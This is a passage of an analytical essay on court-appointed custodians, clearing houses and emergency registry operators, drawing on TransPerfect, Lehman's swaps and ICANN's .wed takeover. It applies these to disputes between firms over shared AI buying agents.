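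Bruce and colleagues argue that a DAO must give up much of its founding idea to use these powers. Its founders typically wanted to replace managers, middlemen and state authority with votes and automatic rules, but bankruptcy puts a court in charge and requires someone to deal with the court on the organisation's behalf. A DAO may not have a choice, since creditors can sometimes force an organisation into bankruptcy.

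As an alternative, Bruce and colleagues imagine BrokeDAO, a platform that would use smart contracts and tokens to liquidate or restructure failing DAOs. They conclude that it would suit only small organisations that operate entirely on blockchains and whose members have similar interests. MakerDAO's experience suggests that size may be the least important of these conditions. Its code could apply one formula to any number of Dai holders because they all had the same kind of claim on collateral the code already controlled.

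Two firms' agents could meet those conditions for deposits and prepaid money, but their other dealings would involve hauliers, banks and customers who haven't accepted the code's rules. The firms' contract could let code pay out the escrow, and it could name a person with authority to deal with everyone else. If the firms can't agree on that person, a court may have to appoint one.

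## A court-appointed custodian for a deadlocked company: TransPerfect

When the owners of a Delaware company can't agree on how to run it, the state's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, can appoint a custodian. Seitz (2017), in *Shawe v. Elting*, the state Supreme Court's decision on the translation company TransPerfect, explains the power. It comes from Section 226 of Delaware's company law, which covers three situations:

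- The shareholders are so divided that they have failed to elect new directors when the old ones' terms ended.
- The directors are so divided that they can't act, the shareholders can't break the tie, and the division is doing the business irreparable injury or threatens to.
- The company has abandoned its business and failed to wind itself up within a reasonable time.

These rules are for solvent companies. If the company is insolvent, the court appoints a receiver instead.

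A judge may refuse to appoint a custodian even when the conditions are met. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) advises that an applicant generally has to show that the deadlock has lasted a significant time and that nothing less drastic would end it. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* describes a 2022 case in which the court refused because the second situation's conditions were not met.

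A custodian's default duty is to continue the business, not to liquidate it. Owners who quarrel over control may still have a healthy company, which is usually worth more as a running business than in pieces. The default also limits how far judges intrude. Before lawmakers revised § 226 in 1967, asking a court to take a deadlocked but solvent company out of its directors' hands was almost hopeless. The revision made this easier, but Delaware's courts still try to keep a custodian's powers to a minimum. The default does not apply in some special cases, such as an abandoned business, or "when the Court shall otherwise order". That phrase became the main point of dispute over TransPerfect. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226* shows that it was still in the law in January 2026.

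### Two founders and one extra share

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded TransPerfect in 1992 while they were a couple at business school. Elting broke off their engagement in 1997, but they kept running the company together. By 2014 it had revenue of more than $470 million and a profit of $79.8 million, according to Samaha's law review note *Shawe v. Elting* (2018).

Elting held 50 of the company's 100 shares, Shawe held 49 and Shawe's mother held one. Her share let the company present itself as majority-owned by women, but Shawe treated that share as his own. The bylaws provided for three directors unless the shareholders chose another number, but Elting and Shawe were the only directors. They had never agreed on how one could buy the other out.

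By late 2012 the founders were practising what Shawe called "mutual hostaging", in which each blocked what the other wanted in order to get something in return. Elting turned down a promising acquisition when Shawe wouldn't approve a $10 million payment to the shareholders. Shawe secretly copied the hard drive of Elting's office computer and obtained about 12,000 confidential messages between Elting and her lawyers. In May 2014 they filed four lawsuits against each other, and Elting asked the court to appoint a custodian to sell the company.

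| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2014 | The Court of Chancery refuses to appoint an interim custodian |
| February–March 2015 | After a six-day trial, the court appoints a mediator |
| 13 August 2015 | The court orders a sale and makes the mediator custodian |
| 18 July 2016 | The court sets the rules of the auction |
| 13 February 2017 | The state Supreme Court upholds the sale order, with one judge dissenting |
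| 19 November 2017 | The custodian signs an agreement to sell Elting's shares to Shawe |
| 15 February 2018 | The Court of Chancery approves the agreement |
| 3 May 2018 | The state Supreme Court upholds the approval |

Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) notes that the court's first refusal came even though both the directors and the shareholders were deadlocked. The founders therefore stayed in charge until the trial. The day before the refusal, Shawe arranged to sit across the aisle from Elting on an overnight flight and pretended it was a coincidence.

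The trial produced detailed evidence of harm to the company. Senior managers called the feud the company's biggest problem and a leading reason people left for competitors. Staff in accounting and finance resigned at unprecedented rates after receiving contradictory orders from the two founders. Major clients raised concerns. Acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5 to 20 per cent of yearly revenue, but the company had made none since 2013.

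The judge, Chancellor Andre Bouchard, considered three remedies. He could do nothing, but Elting would have struggled to sell her half at a fair price, because any buyer would have had Shawe as a partner. He could appoint a third director to break ties, but the founders were fairly young and the court might have had to supervise them for decades. He chose the third option, a sale, which he called a last resort.

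### How the sale worked

The custodian, a lawyer named Robert Pincus, aimed to keep the business running and get the most money for its owners. Until the sale, he was also to act as a third director, voting on significant matters when the founders disagreed. The court let him run the auction, choose the winner and sign the sale agreement on behalf of owners who objected (Bouchard, 2018, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*). It would overrule him only if his decision was arbitrary or unreasonable.

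Pincus considered dividing the company, selling shares to the public, letting one founder buy out the other, and an ordinary auction. He recommended an auction in which the founders could bid, alone or with investors, against outsiders. His bankers approached about 97 firms, and 16 bidders made preliminary offers of $480 million to $1.04 billion. Three bidders remained by November 2017: Shawe; Blackstone, an investment firm that had teamed up with Elting; and H.I.G., which owned TransPerfect's largest competitor.

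The highest headline price was not worth the most to the owners. The table gives the bids in millions of dollars.

| | H.I.G. | Blackstone | Shawe's bid | Shawe's final deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline price | 925 | 740 | 710 | 770 |
| Money held back after the sale | 53.5 | 246.7 | 9 | 9 |
| Estimated amount for the owners after tax and deductions | 554 | 218 | 534.1 | 574.5 |

Blackstone wanted to hold back $200 million until both founders promised not to compete with the company, and Shawe would never make that promise. Pincus thought Shawe could pay more and H.I.G. was near its limit, so he negotiated with Shawe and got the higher price in the last column. Shawe also promised to keep nearly all the staff, whereas Pincus expected H.I.G. to cut jobs. Elting's half came to $385 million before tax.

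Three days after Pincus signed, H.I.G. made a new offer worth about 15 million dollars more to the owners, but the agreement barred him from discussing it. Elting then opposed the sale she had sought, arguing that Shawe had gained from his own misconduct. The figures partly support this. Pincus deducted 35 million dollars from H.I.G.'s bid for likely legal costs, mainly because Shawe and his associates had filed more than a dozen lawsuits, but he deducted only 5 million from Shawe's. With the same 5-million deduction, H.I.G.'s earlier bid would have yielded 584 million, 9.5 million more than Shawe's final deal.

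Bouchard found the deduction reasonable because the lawsuits were a real cost to any other buyer, and he noted that Elting never asked for sanctions against Shawe during the auction, though she could have. Both points are fair, but they leave an owner with an incentive to make a company unpleasant for anyone else to own so that he can buy it more cheaply. The court could have reduced that incentive by charging the expected legal costs to Shawe's share of the proceeds, as Elting suggested, but its sale order required the owners to bear them in proportion to their shares. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018) reports that the state Supreme Court upheld the result.

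### Did the court exceed its power?

Shawe argued on appeal that Section 226 doesn't let a court sell a solvent company against its shareholders' wishes. Four of the five judges held that he had raised this too late, but they answered it anyway. In their view, the section's exception for when the court "shall otherwise order" plainly allows a sale. They also compared the case with Section 273, which lets either owner of a 50-50 joint venture seek its dissolution. Such cases often end in a sale, and only the mother's single share had kept TransPerfect outside that section.

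Justice Karen Valihura dissented. She argued that shares are their owners' personal property, and that Delaware law is explicit when it allows someone to take them without consent, as in a merger. Section 226 mentions liquidating the company and distributing its assets, but not selling the shareholders' shares. She added that nobody had found an earlier case in which a court had used the section to force a sale on an unwilling shareholder. The majority's examples involved owners who had agreed to sell.

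The majority reasonably replied that TransPerfect was a holding company, so the court could have sold the companies it owned and paid out the proceeds, with much the same effect. If a court could break up a healthy business but not sell it whole, the owners would keep their shares on paper but lose money, and employees would lose their jobs. Valihura's point about notice is still serious for the Shawes, who could not have learned from earlier cases that they risked a forced sale. Later owners can learn of that risk from the TransPerfect decision.

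Samaha criticises the court for counting low morale, worried clients and missed acquisitions as irreparable harm, when courts in earlier cases had looked for imminent insolvency or lost revenue. A stricter test of harm would not have changed the outcome, because the founders had formally agreed that they could not elect directors, and a court can appoint a custodian in that situation without proof of harm. Samaha's stronger criticism, which Valihura shares, is that the court tried mediation but did not try a tie-breaking director for a fixed period before ordering the sale. In an earlier case, *Miller v. Miller*, the court had appointed a custodian for two years to break deadlocks between equal owners, and had forbidden him to sell the assets.

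The sale then took more than two and a half years, with Pincus assigned to break ties in the meantime. The company attracted bids of hundreds of millions of dollars at the end, so it could evidently survive for a while under such an arrangement. But the founders knew their partnership was about to end, and might have behaved differently if they had expected to share control for another 20 years.

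### A custodian with one vote

On the day the Supreme Court upheld the TransPerfect sale, the Court of Chancery chose the milder remedy for another company. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains When To Appoint Corporate Custodian* calls this the "normal" kind of case. Laster (2017) recounts in *Kleinberg v. Aharon* that Refael Aharon invented a machine that recovered cellulose from sewage and founded Applied Cleantech to sell it. When he feared that three of the five directors would remove him as chief executive, he filled a sixth seat with his brother-in-law.

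The board then split three to three on whether to sue the company's Canadian partner, and Aharon refused to let it discuss replacing him. He had also ended the company's relationship with its Mexican distributor without asking the board, after a dispute over a repair bill of about $2,193. Laster noted that a deadlock must come from genuine disagreement, so one side can't manufacture it by refusing to consider anything. Aharon accused the investors of doing this, but Laster found that they had honestly lost confidence in Aharon.

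Laster decided against a sale because it would have done more harm than good. An accounting firm had valued the technology at 60 million dollars in 2014, but the company was now in such disarray that a buyer would probably pay only a fraction of that. Laster therefore gave the custodian a seventh vote on the board and some procedural powers:

- to call meetings, chair them and set the agenda;
- to limit discussion and decide when to hold a vote;
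- to hold a valid meeting with only three other directors present, so that neither side could block one by staying away;
- to write the minutes and, if the directors disagreed about what had happened, to record both accounts and his own view.

With a working majority, the board could adopt a new plan and sell shares to new investors, who might then end the deadlock among the shareholders. TransPerfect could not end its deadlock this way, because it was already profitable and its problem was its two owners. A sale suits owners better than a tie-breaker when they would deadlock again on the next decision.

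### When owners can part efficiently

TransPerfect's founders needed a judge partly because they had no procedure for separating. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) worked out when a procedure can dissolve a partnership efficiently, meaning that the owner who values the asset most ends up with all of it. Their model assumes that each owner's value is private and that the values are drawn independently from one known probability distribution. The procedure must also make honesty each owner's best strategy, leave every owner expecting to do at least as well as by keeping their share, and need no outside money.

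Suppose that *n* owners hold shares *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Let *F*(*u*) be the probability that one owner's value is below *u*, and *G*(*u*) = *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻¹ the probability that all the other owners' values are. For each owner *i*, let *v*ᵢ* be the value at which *G* equals that owner's share. Efficient dissolution is possible if and only if

Σᵢ [ ∫ (1 − *F*(*u*)) *u* d*G*(*u*), over *u* above *v*ᵢ*, − ∫ *F*(*u*) *u* d*G*(*u*), over *u* below *v*ᵢ* ] ≥ 0.

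The left side is the money left over, on average, after the procedure has given every owner enough to take part and be honest. With two owners whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a direct calculation gives the same answer:

1. The higher of the two values averages 2/3. If the owners keep their shares, the asset is worth 1/2 to them on average. Dissolution therefore creates an average gain of 1/6.
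2. An owner with value *v* has the higher value with probability *v*, and so expects to end up with a share of *v*. Starting from a share of *r*, the expected change is *v* − *r*.
3. If the owner's value rose by a tiny amount *d*, the owner could act as before and gain an extra (*v* − *r*)*d*. Honesty therefore requires the owner's expected gain to change at the rate *v* − *r*. It is lowest at *v* = *r*, and elsewhere it is higher by (*v* − *r*)²/2.
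4. The lowest gain can't be negative, or that owner would refuse to take part. Averaged over all values of *v*, an owner must therefore receive at least (1 − 3*r* + 3*r*²)/6.
5. Since the shares sum to 1, the two owners together need at least [3(*r*₁² + *r*₂²) − 1]/6. This is no more than the available 1/6 exactly when *r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 2/3.

Each share must therefore lie between about 21 and 79 per cent. Equal owners need only 1/12 (about 0.08), half of the available gain. Owners with a 90–10 split need about 0.24, more than the 0.17 available, so no procedure can always give the asset to the owner who values it most without a subsidy.

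Equal owners have less reason to lie about the asset's value because neither knows in advance who will buy. Overstating the value helps a seller but hurts a buyer. An owner with 90 per cent is much more likely to be the seller if the price is high, and so has a reason to exaggerate. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* contrasts its result with Myerson and Satterthwaite's earlier proof that efficiency is impossible at the extreme, where one person owns everything and the other is an ordinary buyer.

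Elting and Shawe were in effect equal owners, so they were well inside the range. But the theorem shows only that a suitable procedure exists, not that hostile owners will adopt one. It also assumes that neither owner can change what the asset is worth to the other, which Shawe could do by suing the buyer or leaving to compete.

### One owner names a price and the other chooses

In a buy-sell offer, sometimes called a Texas shoot-out, one owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Because the other owner chooses whether to buy or sell, the first has a reason to name a fair price. Bouchard asked Pincus to consider this method for TransPerfect.

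Suppose two equal owners value the whole asset at 60 and 100, so their halves are worth 30 and 50 to them. The owner who values it less names the price.

| Price for a half | Second owner buys and has | Second owner sells and has | Choice | First owner ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 100 − 35 = 65 | 35 | Buy | 35 in cash |
| 55 | 100 − 55 = 45 | 55 | Sell | An asset worth 60, less 55 paid |

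At a price of 35, both owners gain and the asset goes to the owner who values it more. At 55, the second owner sells to the first, who values the asset less. The first owner is left with 5 instead of 30, and the owners' combined wealth falls by 20.

The first owner might name 55 because of a wrong guess about the second. If the first owner believes the second's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *M*, a price of *p* leads to a purchase with probability 1 − 2*p*/*M* and a sale with probability 2*p*/*M*. The first owner then expects

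*p*(1 − 2*p*/*M*) + (60 − *p*)(2*p*/*M*),

which is highest at *p* = 15 + *M*/8. With *M* at 160, the best price is 35. With *M* at 320, it is 55, because the first owner expects the second to pay well for the other half.

Sealed bids avoid this problem when the owners are equal and have the same beliefs about each other. The higher bidder takes everything and pays the other owner half the winning bid. If values are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to a known maximum, each owner does best to bid two thirds of their own value when the other does the same. The bids are 40 and 66.67, and the second owner gets the asset for 33.33. Since both owners bid the same fraction of their value, the one with the higher value always wins.

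Either method can fail if an owner is short of cash, a limit that Pommey (2020) adds to the theory in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*. If the second owner had only 20 in cash and couldn't borrow, a price of 35 would force them to sell to the first owner, even though the second valued the asset more. A richer owner could exploit this by making the offer when the other was short of cash. Letting the owners bring in investors, as Pincus did, reduces this risk.

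### What changes when the asset is an AI agent

Firms A and B trade with each other but own no company together, so Section 226 doesn't cover their dispute. The statute could apply if they formed a Delaware company to run a shared agent and then deadlocked. They could also write a role like the custodian's into their contract.

A shared agent would be easier to divide than TransPerfect in one respect, because software can be copied. If the two owners in the buy-sell example owned only an agent's program, and neither copy reduced the value of the other, each could keep a copy without setting a price or holding an auction. They would then have 160 between them, compared with 100 if the second owner bought out the first.

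If the firms compete, each copy reduces the other's value. Bouchard refused to let Pincus bar whichever founder sold from competing with TransPerfect, because the company might not have had that protection before the auction. Bidders therefore had to allow for a founder starting a rival business. A firm that sold its half of an agent but kept a copy could compete with the buyer the same day. The owners should settle whether the seller may keep a copy before anyone names a price. If the seller may not, the buyer will find it hard to check that every copy has been deleted.

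The rest of what an agent uses is harder to divide:

- **Accounts:** Copying an agent doesn't double the money in its bank account. If both copies keep the login, both can spend the same balance.
- **Data:** Files can be copied, but neither firm would want the other to keep its confidential price limits.
- **Commitments:** If each copy inherits the list of 100,000 dollars of open orders, firm B may pay for the same parts twice. Someone has to assign each order to one copy and tell the supplier which one.

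A court could authorise a custodian to enter the agent's account and could punish an owner who refused access, but its order would not supply a missing password. Both Delaware cases show how an owner can keep practical control of technology. Aharon first said that his company's technical data would fit on a thumb drive, then that moving it would take three engineers four weeks, and finally that most of it was in his head. At TransPerfect, Shawe claimed that software used in more than 70 per cent of translation jobs belonged to a separate company that he and Elting owned, and that TransPerfect's right to use it could be withdrawn. More than 11 people, including the heads of technology and information, left late in the auction. One bidder dropped out, citing both the software dispute and the staff departures.

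A custodian for agents would need administrator access to the servers, the keys that authorise payments, and a list of sub-agents and scheduled tasks. The custodian would first change the passwords and keys so that neither owner could get back in. A lawyer like Pincus could hire engineers for this, as he hired bankers and accountants. The engineers would have to be independent of both firms and know the system well enough not to destroy records or trigger new orders.

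The default duty would also need to change. Continuing the business is a sensible default for a profitable translation company, but a faulty buying agent does harm by continuing to operate. Firms A and B could instead tell their custodian to block new orders, let paid-for shipments go ahead and preserve the records. For decisions that the contract didn't cover, they could follow Laster's model and give the custodian a casting vote and the power to call a meeting even if one firm stayed away.

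The largest difference between TransPerfect and a dispute over interacting AI agents is speed. Elting waited almost four years for a final result, and the court took more than six months from her first request for a sale even to refuse an interim custodian. The firms would therefore have to choose their custodian and arrange access before any dispute. They would also have to cover the custodian's legal costs. Shawe sued Pincus twice, but the court had given Pincus immunity as its appointee and made TransPerfect responsible for his defence. A custodian appointed only by contract would not have that immunity, and might give in to whichever firm seemed more likely to sue. A fund that both firms paid into at the start would make that threat less effective.

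## Neutral operators who take over: Lehman's swaps and failed domain registries

TransPerfect's owners had to ask a judge for a custodian, and the judge then decided what the custodian could do. Banks that trade interest-rate swaps and companies that run internet domains agree in advance, by contract, who will take over and what event allows it. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a clearing house took control of about $9 trillion of its swaps the same morning and disposed of them within three weeks.

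### What a clearing house does

In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum that neither hands over. On a $10 million swap, one party might pay a fixed 4 per cent a year while the other pays the market rate. If the market rate is 5 per cent, the first party receives a net $100,000 for the year. The $9 trillion was the total of these notional sums, so Lehman's possible gains and losses were far smaller.

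After two banks agree a swap, a clearing house replaces it with two contracts, one with each bank. While both banks pay, the clearing house's gains on one contract cancel its losses on the other. If one bank fails, the clearing house still has to honour its contract with the other, and a change in interest rates can then cost it money.

The clearing house protects itself with margin, collateral that members post in advance. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened. Initial margin covers further losses that might build up while the clearing house gets rid of a failed member's contracts.

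A clearing house also reduces the amounts at risk by netting, which means offsetting debts against each other. Suppose bank A owes bank B 100, bank B owes bank C 90, and bank C owes bank A 80.

| | Owes | Is owed | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 80 | Pays 20 |
| Bank B | 90 | 100 | Receives 10 |
| Bank C | 80 | 90 | Receives 10 |

The clearing house reduces debts of 270 to a single payment of 20, which it divides between banks B and C. No two banks could have done this by themselves, because no pair has debts running in both directions.

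Now suppose bank A fails and its creditors eventually get 30 per cent of what it owes them. Without netting, bank B receives 30 instead of 100 but still owes bank C 90, so it may fail too. With a clearing house, bank A owes only 20. The clearing house takes that from bank A's margin, and banks B and C each get their 10.

### Lehman's swaps change hands

LCH.Clearnet (LCH), a London clearing house, cleared about half of the world's interest-rate swaps between banks. Dealers who joined its swap service had to promise to help manage any member's default, supply staff and take on part of the failed member's risk, as de Terán (2008) reported in Financial News. LCH had rehearsed the procedure regularly but had never used it.

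LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) and de Terán's report describe what happened:

1. At 09:15 on Monday 15 September, LCH declared Lehman in default and cut off its access to trading and payments.
2. Six traders from other member banks joined LCH's risk staff under strict confidentiality rules. A rota fixed in advance determined which banks sent them.
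3. By 09:40 the traders had begun to hedge the swaps, which means adding new contracts that gain when the old ones lose. If Lehman's swaps stood to lose $5 million from a small rise in interest rates, for example, the traders would look for contracts that gained $5 million from the same rise. They reviewed the hedges daily.
4. Between 24 September and 3 October, LCH auctioned the hedged swaps to the other members in five portfolios, one for each major currency.
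5. The winning banks took Lehman's place in 66,390 trades.

Because LCH hedged first, it didn't have to sell in a panic. By 23 September, LCH.Clearnet had cut its overall risk from Lehman's default by more than 90 per cent. Without the members' promise to take part, Lehman's rivals could have held back until LCH was desperate to sell.

According to *The Lehman Case*, by the clearing houses' trade association CCP Global, LCH used 35 per cent of Lehman's $2 billion initial margin for the swaps, or about $700 million. LCH did not use its default fund, a reserve that all members pay into.

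LCH acted without waiting for a court. Its *Default Notice* (2008) relied on rules that formed part of its membership agreement with Lehman. The Lehman company that owned the swaps, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, filed for bankruptcy only on 3 October, the day the auctions ended. LCH still had to judge whether Lehman, which had met a margin demand in Paris early that Monday, would also meet one in London.

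LCH had more trouble with Lehman's futures and other exchange-traded contracts. Lehman had mixed its own contracts with those of its customers, who needed to move theirs to another broker. Lehman's traders didn't answer the phone, and LCH couldn't get into Lehman's offices at first. On Monday night LCH received piles of coded printouts when it needed digital files. It had lost about 36 hours by the time staff in New York and London had helped to identify the customers' contracts. LCH could start hedging the cleared swaps within 25 minutes because it was already a party to all of them.

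The 35 per cent figure makes the swap margin look more generous than it may have been. Varma, in *Revisiting CME and LCH handling of Lehman default*, cites an interview in which LCH's chief executive said that margin from one market could cover risk in another. As LCH closed Lehman's positions in other markets, it could use the spare margin to cover risk on the rest and take longer to close them. An energy exchange had been due to move its contracts, and the margin behind them, away from LCH that weekend, but luckily for LCH the parties postponed the move on the Sunday evening. A clearing house that handled only swaps might have had to sell faster and at worse prices.

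### The contracts outside the clearing house

Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives trades, many of them directly with other banks, companies and cities. On Sunday 14 September, large dealers held a special trading session to net their positions before Lehman's expected failure. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, report that little trading took place and the effort largely failed.

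Bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from cancelling contracts or seizing property, but American law exempts derivatives. Each of Lehman's trading partners could therefore choose whether to end its contracts. Those that Lehman owed money generally ended them and claimed what they were due, while those that owed Lehman typically kept theirs open and stopped paying, since Lehman was in default. By 13 November, 733,000 trades had ended.

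Contracts could be ended quickly, but agreeing on their value took longer. The standard agreement based a contract's value on the cost of replacing it, and in the panic of that autumn buyers' and sellers' prices were far apart. The Japanese bank Nomura had appeared to owe Lehman $484 million, but later claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman attributed the reversal to a change in Nomura's valuation method.

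The table shows how far Lehman's administrators had got with about 6,300 contracts, many of which covered several trades.

| Date | Trades identified and matched | Valued | Finally settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 45% | 35% | 6% |
| September 2010 | 95% | 87% | 46% |
| March 2011 | 99% | 99% | 59% |

By March 2011, the administrators had valued almost all the contracts but had not settled two-fifths of them. They made faster progress with the largest banks after replacing individual valuations with a standard formula. Those banks had claimed $21.8 billion, and the plan allowed them $10.3 billion. Creditors received their first payments in April 2012, and about 16 per cent of the contracts were still unsettled at the end of that year.

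Lehman Brothers Special Financing had contracts both inside and outside the clearing house, LCH, so the two groups can be compared. The banks on the other side of its cleared swaps kept their contracts with LCH. By March 2014, its unsecured creditors had recovered about 31 per cent of their approved claims from it, though many could also claim against its parent company.

Clearing doesn't explain the whole difference, because the cleared swaps were also easier to value and sell. *Central Clearing and Resolution* (Cunliffe, 2018), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, notes that clearing works only for fairly standard contracts with reliable prices and enough buyers. But many of the delays arose because thousands of parties chose when to end their contracts and proposed their own values. A neutral administrator with one set of rules could have avoided much of this delay.

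### Two days in which nobody may leave

Regulators have since tried to prevent another rush to cancel. If a large bank's trading partners all cancel their contracts at once and sell the collateral they hold, prices fall and healthy firms lose money too. The Federal Reserve Board's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017) weighs each partner's interest in canceling against this wider harm.

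The remedy is a short stay, here a temporary ban on ending contracts because the bank has failed. It gives the authorities time to move the contracts to a healthy bank. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, sets out the conditions in the FSB's *Temporary stay on early termination rights*:

- The stay has a strict time limit, for example two business days.
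- The failed bank must keep making payments and posting collateral. If it misses one, its partner can leave immediately.
- The authorities must move all of a partner's linked contracts or none of them.

To see why the last condition matters, suppose a customer owes a failing bank 50 on one contract and the bank owes the customer 30 on another, so the customer owes 20 overall. If the authorities moved only the first contract, the customer would pay 50 to the new bank and have to claim 30 from the failed one. At a recovery rate of 30 per cent, the customer would get back 9 and so pay 41 overall instead of 20.

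American law already had such stays, but a foreign court might not enforce them. Trading partners could also cancel contracts with a healthy subsidiary because its parent had failed. The 2017 rule therefore requires the largest banks to write these limits on cancellation into their contracts. ISDA, the derivatives industry's association, had already published an agreement for this purpose, and 18 of the largest dealers joined it in November 2014.

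Firms A and B could use a similar clause. If firm B halted its buying agent, neither firm could use the halt as grounds to cancel open orders for two days, but firm A could still cancel if firm B missed a payment. The clause should also protect firm B's other agents. Otherwise, a supplier could use one agent's fault as an excuse to leave an unrelated contract that had become unprofitable, and firm B would hesitate to report the fault.

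### A clearing house for the parts trade

A clearing house can settle who pays, which a stay only postpones. Suppose the trading platform acted as a clearing house, buying from firm A and selling to firm B, and both firms had posted margin. When firm B halted its agent, the platform would take over the 100,000 dollars of open orders and offer the parts to other buyers. If they paid 85,000 dollars, the platform would take the other 15,000 from firm B's margin and pay firm A in full. Firm B would lose 15,000 dollars instead of buying 100,000 dollars' worth of parts it didn't need, and firm A would have no reason to resist the halt.

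The platform would treat every order as binding and charge the loss to the side that withdrew, so it wouldn't have to decide whether the buying agent was faulty. This is fair if firm B is responsible for its own agent, but not if firm A's agent tricked firm B's, so firm B would still need a way to recover its loss afterwards.

The arrangement also depends on being able to resell the parts. If firm A had made them to firm B's drawings, they might fetch only 10,000 dollars as scrap. Firm B would then have to post 90,000 dollars of margin to cover its orders, and it might prefer to trade without a clearing house.

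### Emergency operators for internet domains

LCH's job was to get rid of Lehman's swaps, whereas when a domain registry fails, someone has to keep its service running. A registry is the company that keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .org. If its computers fail, websites and e-mail addresses under that ending can stop working. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, plans for such failures in its contracts with registries.

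Each registry must deposit copies of its data with an independent escrow agent. ICANN's *Registry Outreach Contractual Compliance* specifies a deposit every day, with a complete copy each Sunday. If a registry failed on a Thursday morning, a replacement could load Sunday's copy and add the later deposits, losing only the changes made since the last one. ICANN kept this requirement in its December 2025 draft contract for new domains and in the July 2026 .web contract.

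The contracts also limit how long each critical service may be down. The table combines *Emergency Thresholds*, from Law Insider's collection of contract clauses, with a related clause on early warnings.

| Service | Heightened alert | ICANN may appoint an emergency operator |
|---|---|---|
| Directing users to the right computer | 24 minutes' downtime in a week | 4 hours' downtime in a week |
| Digital signatures that show an address is genuine | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
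| Registering and changing names | 144 minutes | 24 hours |
| Looking up registration details | 144 minutes | 24 hours |
| Data deposits | 1,008 minutes after a notice about a missing or faulty deposit | When the contract allows release of the deposited data |

At the early stage, ICANN contacts the registry and they look for the fault together, which may include checking whether ICANN's own monitoring is wrong. If the registry reaches the higher limit, ICANN can choose whether to activate one of its standby operators, whereas a stock exchange's circuit breaker acts automatically. Leaving the decision to people lets them take account of an outage that is about to end, but it also means the registry can't be sure what ICANN will do.

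The standby operator already has a contract with ICANN that lists the services it must provide. It can restore the registry's data from escrow, and ICANN can change the central internet record so that traffic goes to the standby operator's computers. Each registry agrees to this change in advance. To pay for continued operation, ICANN can draw on the registry's financial guarantee.

The failed company can't block the takeover by withholding a password, as an owner might do to a court-appointed custodian, because ICANN controls the record that determines which computers count as the registry, and the escrow agent has the data. A custodian for AI agents would be in a similar position if a trading platform recognised each agent by a key that the platform could reassign.

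### The first emergency takeover

The domain .wed sold couples an address for their wedding. It charged $150 for the first two years and up to $30,000 after that, which discouraged people from staying, and DomainGang's *Wedding crashed* counted only 36 registered names. At the end of November 2017, the registry, Atgron, lost the company that ran its technical systems (Murphy, 2017, *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?*). On 7 December, ICANN activated Nominet, which runs Britain's .uk domain, as emergency operator.

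The takeover was an easy test of the procedure because there were few customers and Murphy understood that the transfer was "controlled", so Nominet probably didn't have to rebuild the service after a sudden collapse. DomainIncite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand* reports that ICANN had also rehearsed with .doosan, a Korean conglomerate's unused domain. Neither case shows how well the procedure would work for a domain with millions of names.

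Handing .wed on to a permanent operator was harder than taking it over. ICANN did not end Atgron's contract until October 2020. ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) described .wed as the only domain to have entered the emergency programme by then, and said ICANN would look for a permanent successor. IANA's official entry for the domain, *Delegation Record for .WED*, still listed Nominet's servers and the emergency programme in January 2025, more than seven years after the takeover.

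A standby operator can restore a service within days, but perhaps nobody will want to own a business that earns almost nothing. Contracts for AI agents should therefore set an end date for emergency operation. If no successor appears by then, the operator could give customers notice, return their data and close the service.

### What a standby operator for agents would need

Software buyers have long used escrow agents to hold a supplier's source code in case the supplier fails. The AI rules that Perez surveyed include little like this. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, with an option to move work from a dangerous model to a backup system.

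A deposit for firm B's buying agent would have to include its instructions, saved memory, permissions, sub-agents and open orders. It probably couldn't include the model, which belongs to another company. The standby operator would need either its own licence for the model or a tested substitute, and a substitute might interpret the same instructions differently.

Daily copies would also be too old, since an agent that settled an invoice every 30 seconds could make 2,880 payments between deposits. The platform would be a better source for open orders because it could record each trade as it happened, as LCH did with its swaps. The escrow agent could hold material that changes slowly, such as instructions and lists of permissions. It shouldn't hold live passwords, because a thief who broke in could then control every customer's agents. The platform should issue new passwords to the standby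 operator at the takeover.

If firm B's agent orders too many parts because of a bad instruction, an exact copy will do the same, so the standby operator should place no new orders until someone has found the cause. But if an agent works well and its owner has gone bankrupt, the owner's customers would want the copy running as soon as possible.

Someone has to fund the neutral operator's work before it is needed. LCH already held Lehman's margin, and ICANN can call on a registry's financial guarantee. An operator that had to collect its fee from firms A and B once they were in dispute would probably wait for the money before starting work.

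### When the neutral body fails

A clearing house takes on many small risks that the firms trading through it would otherwise bear, so if it fails, all of them are in trouble at once. According to Finextra's *BofE's Tucker calls for CCP reform*, Paul Tucker of the Bank of England answered "mayhem" when asked what would happen if one failed, and thought it could be worse than the failure of a large bank.

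Cunliffe accepts that clearing concentrates risk but considers this better than the earlier tangle of contracts between banks. Clearing houses also cover a failed member's losses in layers. If the failure costs 100 and the member's margin covers 70, the clearing house might pay the next 5 from its own capital and take the other 25 from the default fund. If the fund ran out, it could demand more money from members and finally cancel contracts. In 2017, British clearing houses held about £145 billion of initial margin and £10 billion in default funds. Cunliffe says a clearing house would exhaust its default fund only if its two largest members and others failed in extreme conditions.

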